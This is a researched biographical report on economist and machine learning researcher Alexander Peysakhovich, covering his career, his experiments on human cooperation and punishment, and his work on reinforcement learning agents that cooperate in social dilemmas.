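# Alexander Peysakhovich: from behavioral economics to AI research

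## Education, employers and collaborators

Alexander Peysakhovich is a behavioral economist and machine learning researcher. Behavioral economics is the study of how people actually make choices, including those that a model of pure self-interest fails to predict. His early papers report experiments on why people cooperate, punish and gamble. By August 2016 he was at Facebook, where he worked on the News Feed and then at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). He has been at Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California, since 2023 or earlier. Nearly all his papers have co-authors.

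### Studies and dissertation

Most of what is publicly known about his education comes from a 2017 Pacific Standard profile, *Alexander Peysakhovich's Theory on Artificial Intelligence*, part of a list of thirty thinkers under thirty. He studied mathematics and economics at New York University, where he became interested in game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. His mentor, the game theorist Adam Brandenburger, urged him towards a career in science. He graduated in 2009 and went to Harvard that year, intending to work on "very theoretical problems."

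Peysakhovich's advisers, the Nobel laureate economist Alvin Roth and the game theorist Drew Fudenberg, encouraged even his odder ideas but pushed him towards data. He told the magazine that most of his fellow students did not take his ideas very seriously, and that he would have dropped out without the two advisers. This is his own account, given some years later, but his dissertation fits it, because two of its three essays report experiments and only the last is pure theory.

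Peysakhovich defended his dissertation in 2012, as Roth recalled in a blog post, *Here's Alex Peysakhovich, on a list of top 30 thinkers under 30* (2017). The record in Harvard's DASH repository, *Peysakhovich, Alexander*, gives the title as "Essays in Behavioral Economics" and the date as March 2013. The dissertation covers social preferences (how much people care about what happens to others), ambiguity aversion (the dislike of bets with unknown odds) and self-control.

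In the essay on social preferences, Peysakhovich and Aurelie Ouss study what makes people punish someone who has broken a norm. In their experiments, people responded to what punishing cost them personally, but not necessarily to what it cost society. They also ignored the chance that an offender would be caught, whereas the economic theory of deterrence calls for harsher penalties when detection is rare. Punishment by others did not fully replace a person's own punishment of an offender. As a result, the total punishment from a group rarely matched the amount the theory recommends.

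For the essay on ambiguity, Peysakhovich and Uma Karmarkar gave people partial information about a gamble with unknown odds. Good news greatly raised the price people put on the gamble, while bad news changed it much less. One reason is that bad news lowers the estimated chance of winning but also removes some of the ignorance that people dislike, and the two effects partly cancel. The other is that when information leaves room for interpretation, people are less likely to use the unfavorable part.

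The self-control essay starts from a model by Fudenberg and David Levine in which a person consists of a patient long-run self and an impulsive short-run self. Such a person can sign a contract to resist temptation. A "stick" contract charges a fine for giving in, and a "carrot" contract pays a reward for holding out. Peysakhovich showed that either can work as well as a binding commitment, but carrots have practical advantages. A looming fine creates a new temptation to cancel the contract, and carrots also work better when people slip by accident and allow more flexibility.

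### From the laboratory to Facebook

After his doctorate, he held a research post with both Martin Nowak and David Rand, who study cooperation. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 *Nature* paper by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, lists Peysakhovich at Nowak's group, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, and at Rand's department, Yale psychology. His page on Academic Tree, a user-edited database, describes him as a postdoctoral researcher under each of them. Neither source dates the post, which falls somewhere between his defense in 2012 and his first appearance at Facebook in 2016.

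In a company announcement, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) explained a change to how Facebook's News Feed ranks posts. Peysakhovich signed it as a research scientist, but Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, called him a data scientist the same day. He therefore joined Facebook by August 2016, and probably after the 2014 *Nature* paper.

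Peysakhovich most likely moved to FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, between August 2016 and June 2017, although the August 2016 announcement does not name his team. On his blog in June 2017, Roth quoted a Pacific Standard profile that described Peysakhovich as a scientist in the laboratory who had previously worked on the News Feed algorithm.

In the profile he comes across as a researcher with little patience for disciplinary borders, or for elegant ideas without evidence. "There's lots of theory in science that sounds reasonable but is completely false," he said. He named as his idol Herbert Simon, who won both the Nobel Prize in economics and the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. What he wanted from machines was help with decisions, and for that they had to find causes in data as well as correlations. (On his homepage he remarks that the article makes him seem much more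 interesting than he is.)

Peysakhovich wrote on his homepage that he wanted to apply lessons from behavioral economics to the design of artificial agents, and to build machine learning tools that would improve the study of people and markets. He had also found that work on Facebook's products was a good source of basic research questions. The page still introduces him as a senior research scientist at FAIR, but it is long out of date, and its list of publications stops in 2018.

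No source gives the date he left the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. The homepage shows him still there in 2018. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) gives his employer as Sutter Hill Ventures in October 2023, so he had left by then. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Alexander Peysakhovich* page lists a 2022 paper on analyzing many experiments at once, whose authors include his FAIR colleague Adam Lerer. This hints that he left in 2022 or 2023, but coauthorship is weak evidence of a shared employer.

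### Sutter Hill Ventures

Peysakhovich's papers since then show that he still trains models while working at Sutter Hill, an investment firm. *MONET* (Peysakhovich, Berman and colleagues, December 2025), a report on generating images of stained cells, lists him at both Sutter Hill and Integrated Biosciences, a company in Redwood City, California. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, April 2026) lists only Sutter Hill. It is unclear whether he had left Integrated Biosciences by then or just did the later work in his Sutter Hill role. None of the three papers states his job title.

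Fudenberg's list of former students, MIT Economics' *Primary or Secondary Advisor to the Following Students*, also gives Sutter Hill as Peysakhovich's placement, next to the year 2013. He was at Yale and Facebook before Sutter Hill, so it wasn't his first job, and the entry is presumably an update in the wrong column.

### Main collaborators

Peysakhovich told Pacific Standard that he was proudest of having learned enough about many fields to work on the problems that interested him. His co-authors range from neuroscientists to statisticians, and five of them are the most relevant to the rest of this report.

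David Rand has a bachelor's degree in computational biology and a doctorate in systems biology, according to Boston University's *Principal Investigators*. He runs experiments on the tension between intuition and deliberation, and on cooperation and misinformation. He was at Yale when he and Peysakhovich did most of their work together. He is now at Cornell, according to his website.

Martin Nowak is a Harvard mathematician and biologist who studies how cooperation can survive natural selection, given that a cooperator gives up something to help a competitor. His paper *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* describes five mechanisms that make this possible. One is direct reciprocity, in which individuals meet repeatedly and can return each other's favors.

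Adam Lerer was Peysakhovich's main collaborator on software agents at FAIR. Their joint papers run from 2017 to 2023, and by the time of the last one Lerer had moved to Google DeepMind.

Christian Kroer works on the computation of markets and games. He won a Facebook fellowship in 2016 and interned that summer in the company's data science group, as he recounts in Meta Research's *Q&A with Christian Kroer, Columbia professor and Facebook Fellowship alum* (2021). He says the internship shaped his later interests. He returned for a postdoctoral year and then became a professor at Columbia. He and Peysakhovich wrote a 2019 paper about very large markets with Eric Sodomka and Nicolás Stier Moses, the two researchers he had worked with during his internship.

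William Berman is Peysakhovich's most frequent co-author from the Sutter Hill years. The two published an image-generation model in 2024, and the cell-imaging report lists Berman under both of Peysakhovich's affiliations.

### The ideas behind the research

Much of this work concerns one problem, whose simplest version is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. For example, cooperating might cost a player $1 and give the partner $3, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing.

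| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | player $2, partner $2 | player −$1, partner $3 |
| **Player defects** | player $3, partner −$1 | player $0, partner $0 |

A player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, a defector earns $3 instead of $2, and against another defector, nothing instead of losing $1. But if both defect, they earn nothing, when they could have earned $2 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate.

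An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because a player who switches to cooperating goes from $0 to −$1. If both players cooperate, either can go from $2 to $3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore a prediction about where self-interested players might settle, but the outcome isn't necessarily good.

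The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Players choose how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pot doubles. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from $40 to $80 and each player leaves with $20. If one player contributes nothing, the pot grows from $30 to $60 and everyone receives $15, so the player who kept $10 leaves with $25. Each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to that player, so a selfish player gives nothing, and four selfish players leave with $10 each.

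Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can respond to earlier moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, two tit-for-tat players earn $20 each, while a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets $3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If every round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, because the $1 gained by defecting today is worth no more than the cooperation it puts at risk. Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation* made the strategy famous. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* estimates that researchers have since run thousands of experiments on human cooperation.

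A computer program can also learn to play through reinforcement learning, in which engineers train it by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In this game, the reward could be its winnings in dollars. The program's policy is the rule it uses after training to pick its next action. "Cooperate if the partner cooperated last time" and "always defect" are both policies.

The Q function is the total reward to expect from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose three rounds remain, the partner plays tit-for-tat and will cooperate this round, and the program's policy is always to defect. Defecting now brings $3, then nothing in the last two rounds, so its Q value is 3. Cooperating now brings $2, then $3 when the program defects while the partner copies its earlier cooperation, then nothing, so its Q value is 5. Defecting now is therefore a mistake. One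 standard way to improve a policy is to compare Q values in every situation and switch to the action with the highest. Q values also depend on the policy followed afterwards. If the program's policy were to cooperate in the later rounds, the values would be 6 for cooperating now and 4 for defecting.

The same terms apply to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the rule that picks the next token based on the text so far. The reward usually comes only when the text is complete. Peysakhovich and Berman apply this framework to a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. In their work, a token's Q value is the expected reward from the finished molecule if the model adds that token now and then continues as usual.

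In self-play, copies of a program learn by playing each other, so no human opponents are needed. This works well in contests such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can go badly in a social dilemma. If two copies play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and each is rewarded only for its own winnings, both learn to defect because defecting pays $1 more against either move, and both end up with nothing.

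## Experiments on how people cooperate

Many people cooperate in one-round social dilemmas, even with anonymous strangers they will never meet again. In papers published between 2014 and 2016, Peysakhovich and his co-authors studied how consistent such people are and how much a game's rules affect what they do.

### Are the same people always cooperative?

In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand tested whether people are consistent in how much they cooperate. More than 1,400 people played several games for money, including the public goods game, the dictator game and the trust game. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a partner who has no say. In the trust game, a player can give money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. People who gave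 more in one game tended to give more in the others, and the link was just as strong between decisions an average of 124 days apart.

Participants could also pay to reduce someone else's earnings. According to McAuliffe et al. (2018), the team used factor analysis to look for groups of decisions that rise and fall together. The cooperation games formed one group and the punishment games another, so a generous person isn't especially likely to punish others.

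Biologists use "phenotype" to mean an observable trait. Although the word may suggest genes, games like these cannot separate genetic causes from environmental ones, as *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* points out. The paper also reports that cooperation was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* found that people also behaved fairly consistently across ten situations, including sharing, trust and coordination. This consistency has broader support from later work than any other finding in this section.

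Epstein, Peysakhovich and Rand used the same consistency to predict people's choices in *The Good, the Bad, and the Unflinchingly Selfish* (2016). Each of 1,067 people made 20 decisions about whether to cooperate, and the team used the first 15 to predict the last five. They scored a model by the chance that it would assign a higher probability of cooperation to a random cooperative decision than to a random selfish one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

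A model with separate settings for every person scored 0.89. A much simpler model scored 0.88 by sorting people into three types: those who had cooperated at least half the time, those who had done so less often, and those who never had. The simpler model's score is impressive, but the last five decisions were of the same kind as the first 15, and it is harder to predict how someone will treat a colleague next year.

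### Voting to leave something for the next group

Even a group made up mostly of cooperators can ruin a shared resource. Hauser and colleagues studied this with 3,065 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Their game works as follows:

1. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units. Each can take between 0 and 20 units, at 5 cents a unit.
2. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. If they take more, it stays empty, and no later generation earns a bonus.
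3. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five generations on average.

The sustainable share is ten units each. A player who takes 20 earns $1 instead of 50 cents, and only later players lose out. Unlike in a public goods game, players gain nothing from the generosity of others in their own group. Restraint still benefits the generations as a whole, which can expect to take 250 units in total if every group stops at 50, compared with 100 if the first group takes everything.

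When players chose freely, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Yet only four of the 18 pools that passed to a second generation were full, and none was full by the fourth generation, because a single defector could empty a pool. If four players take exactly 10 units each and a fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is emptied. If 68% of people cooperate, a random group of five has no defectors only about 15% of the time.

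In the voting treatment, each player proposed an amount, and everyone in the group received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The table shows the outcome for a group of three cooperators and two defectors under each rule.

| Rule | What the players take | Total | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 70 | empty pool |
| Vote binds all five | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | full pool |
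| Vote binds only the three cooperators | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 70 | empty pool |

The defectors cannot move the median, however much they ask for. But if three of the five were selfish, the median would be 20 and the vote would empty the pool. Economists who assume everyone is selfish would therefore expect voting to fail here. It works only because most people will give up some money for strangers. With 68% cooperators, a random group of five has a cooperative majority about 81% of the time.

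Voting also changed how much people asked for, with 88% proposing ten units or fewer. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperators, who will hold back if others do. Such a person has to trust all four of the others when everyone chooses freely, but only two of them when the group votes. Voting also ensures that nobody ends up with less than someone who asked for more.

The team also made cooperation harder by reducing the chance of another generation to 70% or 60%, or the sustainable total to 40 or 30 units. Voting still did much better than free choice had under the easier conditions. But when the vote bound only three of the five players, it mostly failed. In simulations based on participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players.

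*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports a similar game with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Groups left a full pool 16.7% of the time without voting and 87.5% with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1% and 84.6%. The effect is large in both studies, but Hauser worked on both, so this is not an independent replication.

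Balmford and colleagues also applied the median rule to choices that people had made without a vote. When the limit was known, this raised the simulated success rate from 19% to 33%, while real voting reached 90%, so most of the benefit of voting came from people asking for less. When the limit was uncertain, the median rule alone raised the rate from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for real voting, so most of the benefit came from the rule itself.

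### Can rules create habits?

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue* (2015), tested whether rules that reward cooperation also change how people behave once the rules are gone. In a Harvard laboratory, 96 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 points a round and mutual defection paid 1, with 30 points worth $1. The experimenters assigned each session to one of two environments:

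- **Cooperative:** Defecting against a cooperator paid 5 points, and each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. A defector gained 1 point at once but risked losing 3 points a round for seven more rounds on average.
- **Uncooperative:** Defecting against a cooperator paid 6 points, and the chance of another round was only 1 in 8. A defector gained 2 points and risked an expected loss of about 0.4, so cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

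After about 50 rounds, everyone played the same one-shot games, in which generosity could bring no later reward. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative environment. In the trust game, the cooperative group returned 33.7% of the money available and the uncooperative group 22.1%. The experimenters gave the uncooperative group a larger starting sum to make up for its lower winnings, so earnings do not explain these differences.

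Players might have given less only because they had learned to expect the worst of the other participants. To check, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans, in which the dictator's money went to someone who had not played the earlier games. The gap remained, at 27.4% versus 16.5%.

These results are consistent with the evidence for a stable trait, which means that the more generous people in a group tend to stay the more generous ones, even if the whole group becomes more or less generous. The experiment had no neutral group, so it's unclear whether one environment raised generosity or the other lowered it. It also measured behavior only within minutes. Peysakhovich and Rand note that in related studies by other researchers, cooperation decayed quickly once the rules stopped rewarding it. They call their result a proof of concept.

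### Why people punish

Punishment can deter selfish behavior, but it is costly. Ouss and Peysakhovich (2015) published the punishment research from Peysakhovich's dissertation as *When Punishment Doesn't Pay*. They argue that people treat punishment more like a private good, which they buy for their own satisfaction. They call this "cold glow," a play on "warm glow," the economists' term for the pleasure of giving. Standard economic theory instead treats punishment as a public good, worth its cost only as far as it benefits society.

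The difference matters because people who punish for their own satisfaction can punish too much or too little. If the best fine for an offense is $6, and each witness is satisfied only by personally taking $2 from the offender, a single witness will take too little and ten will take $20. People may also punish too little if they ignore the odds of detection, as those in the experiments did. If a theft brings $5 and the victim catches one thief in four, the fine has to reach $20 before theft stops paying, but they may think $5 is enough.

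The motive for punishing also depends on what people are used to. In a second *Habits of Virtue* experiment, 122 people played in one of the two environments, then watched others play and could spend up to 20 points on punishment. Each point spent took five from the offender. People from the cooperative environment spent more on punishing selfish strangers, although they had nothing to gain by it. The environments made no clear difference to how much people punished low contributors in their own public goods group, where they might also have wanted revenge.

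### Is cooperation intuitive?

Peysakhovich and Rand explained why habits might carry over from one game to another with the social heuristics hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, so cooperating becomes automatic. In a one-shot game with strangers, they have to stop and think to see that selfishness would earn more. In *Habits of Virtue*, the environment had a clear effect on the 65 people who missed at least one of three trick questions designed to catch hasty thinkers, but no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. That fits the hypothesis, but people who do well on such questions may also differ from the rest in many other ways.

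Time pressure offers a more direct test, because experimenters can assign it at random. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly. In *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014), Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues pooled all 15 time-pressure experiments on cooperation that they had run over two years, covering 6,910 decisions. In the usual design, some participants have to choose within ten seconds and others have to wait at least that long. Time pressure increased cooperation on average, but the effect varied widely, partly with participants' experience of such experiments.

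Other teams had mixed results. *Habits of Virtue* cites three studies, including *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, that found no effect. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a registered replication, for which 21 laboratories agreed on the methods and the main analysis before collecting data. Overall, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is essentially no effect.

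But about 66% of the people under time pressure had missed the ten-second limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues counted only those who obeyed the time rules, as the 2012 paper had done, the time-pressure group contributed about 10 points more. Researchers then disagreed mainly about which analysis to believe.

Leaving out slow people can create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of all people are quick and always give $8, while the other half are slow and always give $4. The time-pressure group and the waiting group then both give $6 on average. If the researchers drop slow people from the time-pressure group, its average rises to $8. The waiting group loses almost nobody, because quick people can also wait, so its average stays near $6. Time pressure then seems to increase giving by $2, although it changed nobody's decision.

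Counting everyone avoids this bias but dilutes any real effect, because many people in the time-pressure group exceeded the time limit. Rand made this objection in his reply to the replication. Dilution is a fair concern, but it doesn't fully explain the replication's result. If time pressure added 10 points for the third who obeyed the limit, the whole group should still have given about 3 points more. In 2018 Rand added that participants who have seen many such experiments may no longer respond with their everyday habits.

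*Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) describes a better experiment, designed to get nearly everyone to obey the time limit. Its results supported the hypothesis. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* makes a different criticism. In the usual design, people can think for as long as they like on the instruction screen before the clock starts. When the time limit also covered the instructions, cooperation fell. That may reveal a selfish first impulse, but people who have to rush through the rules may also misunderstand the game.

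In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, time pressure seemed to have no effect once players met a partner they had played before. The authors consider this consistent with the hypothesis, since people had by then learned how their partners behaved. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both an effect and its absence is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance which to expect.

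Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, haven't settled the argument either. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 51 studies of games in which selfishness paid best, and found about 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition. His 2019 update, with 91 experiments, still found a positive effect. "Most people think we are intuitively selfish," he told Nautilus in *Selfishness Is Learned*, but his experiments suggested the opposite.

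In 2020, Kvarven and colleagues reached a more skeptical conclusion from 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants. They found a small positive effect overall, but no clear effect when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Such instructions may bring out intuition, or may just lead participants to think the experimenter wants generosity.

The broad claim that hurrying people makes them more cooperative has therefore not held up. A narrower version might still be true, for example among people who are new to these games and understand the rules. The findings on stable differences between people and on voting don't depend on whether either version is true. The basic result of *Habits of Virtue* doesn't either, although its explanation in terms of intuition is now less certain.

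### From one-dollar games to life outside

An obvious worry about these experiments is that the payments were small. In the voting game, a cooperator gave up 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were about as cooperative online as in laboratories that paid roughly ten times as much, so the stakes may matter less than expected. But even ten times 50 cents is only $5, far less than a fishing crew gives up by leaving fish in the sea.

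Online samples are more varied than the usual groups of students, but they still consist of people who do small tasks on the internet. Hauser and colleagues also kept only the participants who passed two quizzes on the rules, roughly half of those who took them. Figures like the 68% who cooperated might therefore be quite different in another population. The comparison between voting and free choice is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one rule or the other.

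Some evidence suggests that people's behaviour in the games reflects how they act in real life. Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, linked people's cooperativeness to their environmental views and behaviour. Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after accounting for income, inequality and corruption. However, this correlation across 128 countries does not show that voting is the cause, because countries differ in many other ways.

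The game also leaves out much of what makes real decisions about the future hard. Real future generations include our own descendants, who may be richer than we are and have better technology. A computer enforced the vote in the experiment, but governments that agree to limit their emissions can still break the agreement.

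## Software agents that learn to cooperate

At Facebook, Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer turned from how people cooperate to how to build software that cooperates. They started from Robert Axelrod's practical question of how a person should behave in a social dilemma, which he had answered with tit-for-tat. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) looked for an artificial agent with the same strengths. It should begin by cooperating, avoid being exploited, forgive, and be simple enough for a partner to understand.

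Tit-for-tat works only if each move is clearly cooperative or selfish. In a video game, a move left or right may not be clearly either, because its effect on the other player may come many moves later. The agent also meets each partner only once, so it has to respond within a single game.

Ordinary self-play doesn't reliably produce cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained simple programs on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each game starting as if both players had just cooperated. The programs could have learned tit-for-tat, but they reliably learned to cooperate only when cooperating had the highest payoff anyway.

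### Tit-for-tat for video games

The two researchers called their solution approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. They tested it in a game called Coins, in which two players move around a small board and each owns one color of coin. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it belongs to the other player, that player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest if each collects only their own color, but each can earn more by also taking the other's coins.

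The method has five steps:

1. Train two policies by self-play. Agents rewarded for their own points learn a selfish policy, and agents rewarded for both players' points learn a cooperative one.
2. Start the real game by cooperating, and check each of the partner's moves. The partner's gain from a move is its Q value minus the Q value of the move the cooperative policy would have made, assuming that both players cooperate afterwards.
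3. Add up these gains, and keep cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, play the selfish policy for k turns.
5. Reset the total to zero and cooperate again.

The agent chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than it gained:

V(cooperate) − V(defect for k turns, then cooperate) > α × total gain

Here V is the partner's expected future reward when both players behave as described, and α is a number above 1 that sets how harsh the punishment is. (The paper prints the two V terms in the opposite order, evidently by mistake, since the left side would then be negative.)

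Suppose a partner's Q value is 11 for taking one of the agent's coins and 10 for leaving it. Each theft then gains the partner 1 point. If the threshold is 2.5, the agent tolerates two thefts and starts punishing after the third, which brings the total to 3. If α is 1.5, the partner must lose more than 4.5 points from the punishment. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.1 points a turn more to the partner than mutual defection, 46 turns of mutual defection are enough, because the partner loses 4.6 points.

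Because of the threshold, a partner who stopped after two thefts would keep 2 points. Without one, though, small errors in the estimates would lead the agent to punish honest partners.

The agent estimates the gains by simulating many copies of the game, half starting with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one. This takes a lot of computation, but training a network to predict Q values instead proved difficult. Small biases in the predictions add up over a game, and cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of theft.

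The table shows the average score of the player in each row of Coins.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a selfish agent | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Selfish agent** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Two amTFT agents score 63 each, nearly as much as two pure cooperators and far more than two selfish agents. A partner facing amTFT scores 65 by cooperating and 32 by being selfish, whereas a selfish partner does very well against a pure cooperator. But amTFT still loses 14 points to a selfish agent, because it resumes cooperating after each punishment and the partner can cheat again.

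Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter agent, which defected forever once its partner made a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made. It scored only 2 against itself, because two cooperators may take different routes to the same coins and the agent treated every difference as defection. amTFT ignores differences that bring the partner no gain.

The second test was a version of the Atari game Pong in which scoring earned a player 1 point and took 2 from the opponent, so the best joint outcome was for nobody to score. Two amTFT agents playing each other lost 2 points each, while two selfish agents lost 7 each. It is less clear that a partner did better by cooperating with amTFT. In the paper's summary table, a partner does 2.5 points better by cooperating, but in the full tournament results, it loses about 4 points whether or not it cooperates.

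Finally, the researchers paired amTFT with an agent that was still learning to play Coins. That agent learned to cooperate, while learners paired with pure cooperators or selfish agents learned to grab every coin. Training was too unstable for the researchers to repeat the experiment in Pong.

### Judging a partner by results

amTFT has to see the partner's moves and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed a simpler agent that only looks at its own rewards. This agent, CCC for short, cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly:

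threshold = (1 − α) × reward with a cooperator + α × reward with a selfish partner

Both rewards are what the agent earns per turn while cooperating, and α, now a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. For example, if the agent earns 1 point a turn with a cooperator and 0.2 with a selfish partner, an α of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.8. In short games the agent also allows for bad luck, which it estimates from simulated games.

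Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in the long run a cooperative partner gets the full reward of cooperation, while a partner who keeps the agent's reward below its threshold gets no more than they would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run average rewards don't depend on how the game starts. A partner who has cheated can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize."

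In their game Fishery, two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point to whoever catches it, but if left alone, it swims across the lake, matures and is worth 3 points to the other player. Selfish agents caught everything. CCC agents left young fish for cooperative partners, soon stopped doing so for selfish ones, and scored well when paired with each other.

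In the modified Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. But it was weaker in a version where each point scored had a 10% chance of taking 20 points from the other player, instead of always taking 2. The average loss is the same, but a player who has conceded ten points still has a 35% chance of having lost nothing, so a CCC agent may go on cooperating with a defector for a long time.

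In games of 1,000 turns, partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting against CCC than by cooperating. Against amTFT, which considers the expected loss from a move, they earned 2.5 points more by cooperating. But two CCC agents playing each other lost only 0.2 points each, while two amTFT agents lost 3.6 each. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that a good agent should consider both intentions and outcomes.

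### Coordinating with strangers

Agents can also do badly when nobody has a reason to cheat. In a stag hunt, two players can hunt together or forage separately. Hunting together gives both players the highest reward and is an equilibrium, but foraging separately is also an equilibrium, because a player who hunts alone does badly. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies agents that also value their partner's reward.

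Suppose two players get 2 points each for hunting together, while a player who forages gets 1 and a player who hunts alone loses 2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. For an agent that values both players' rewards equally, 37.5% is enough, because foraging could leave its partner to hunt alone. Once one agent hunts more often, hunting becomes more rewarding for the other.

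In the simplest two-player simulations, one such prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, one prosocial agent had a large effect at the center of a star-shaped network but little effect in a network where everyone was connected. When the group's success depended on its least hardworking member, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. In a social dilemma, a selfish partner can also exploit a prosocial agent.

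Some equilibria are conventions, such as driving on the left or the right. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a traffic simulation in which some groups of ten agents learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. The researchers therefore added a reward during self-play for matching a few observed moves from the group an agent would join. Twenty observations were enough for an agent to learn which side of the road to use, but far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

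In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and a fourth co-author studied coordination between partners who have never observed each other. In the main example, two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger will probably have settled on another, so the expected payoff is only about 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

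Other-Play finds such choices by shuffling the interchangeable parts of the game, such as the nine levers, for each agent's training partner. The team tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, by shuffling the colors of the cards. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when agents also learned to predict which cards were playable.

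Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but it is the only one in this group of papers with human partners.

Other-Play requires a specification, in advance, of which parts of the game are interchangeable. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that it is not always the best solution, contrary to the original paper's claim. When several incompatible strategies do equally well under Other-Play, separately trained agents can still choose different ones.

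### Working out what people want

An agent meant to help people also has to infer their goals. The usual method assumes that people choose rationally and works backwards from their choices to their goals. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018), the only paper discussed here that he wrote alone, Peysakhovich asked what happens when people don't choose rationally.

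His example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive system 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while the reflective system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the decision but loses some value if it overrules system 1. Kale is worth 2 more than the donut to system 2, so the dieter eats kale if the loss is below 2.

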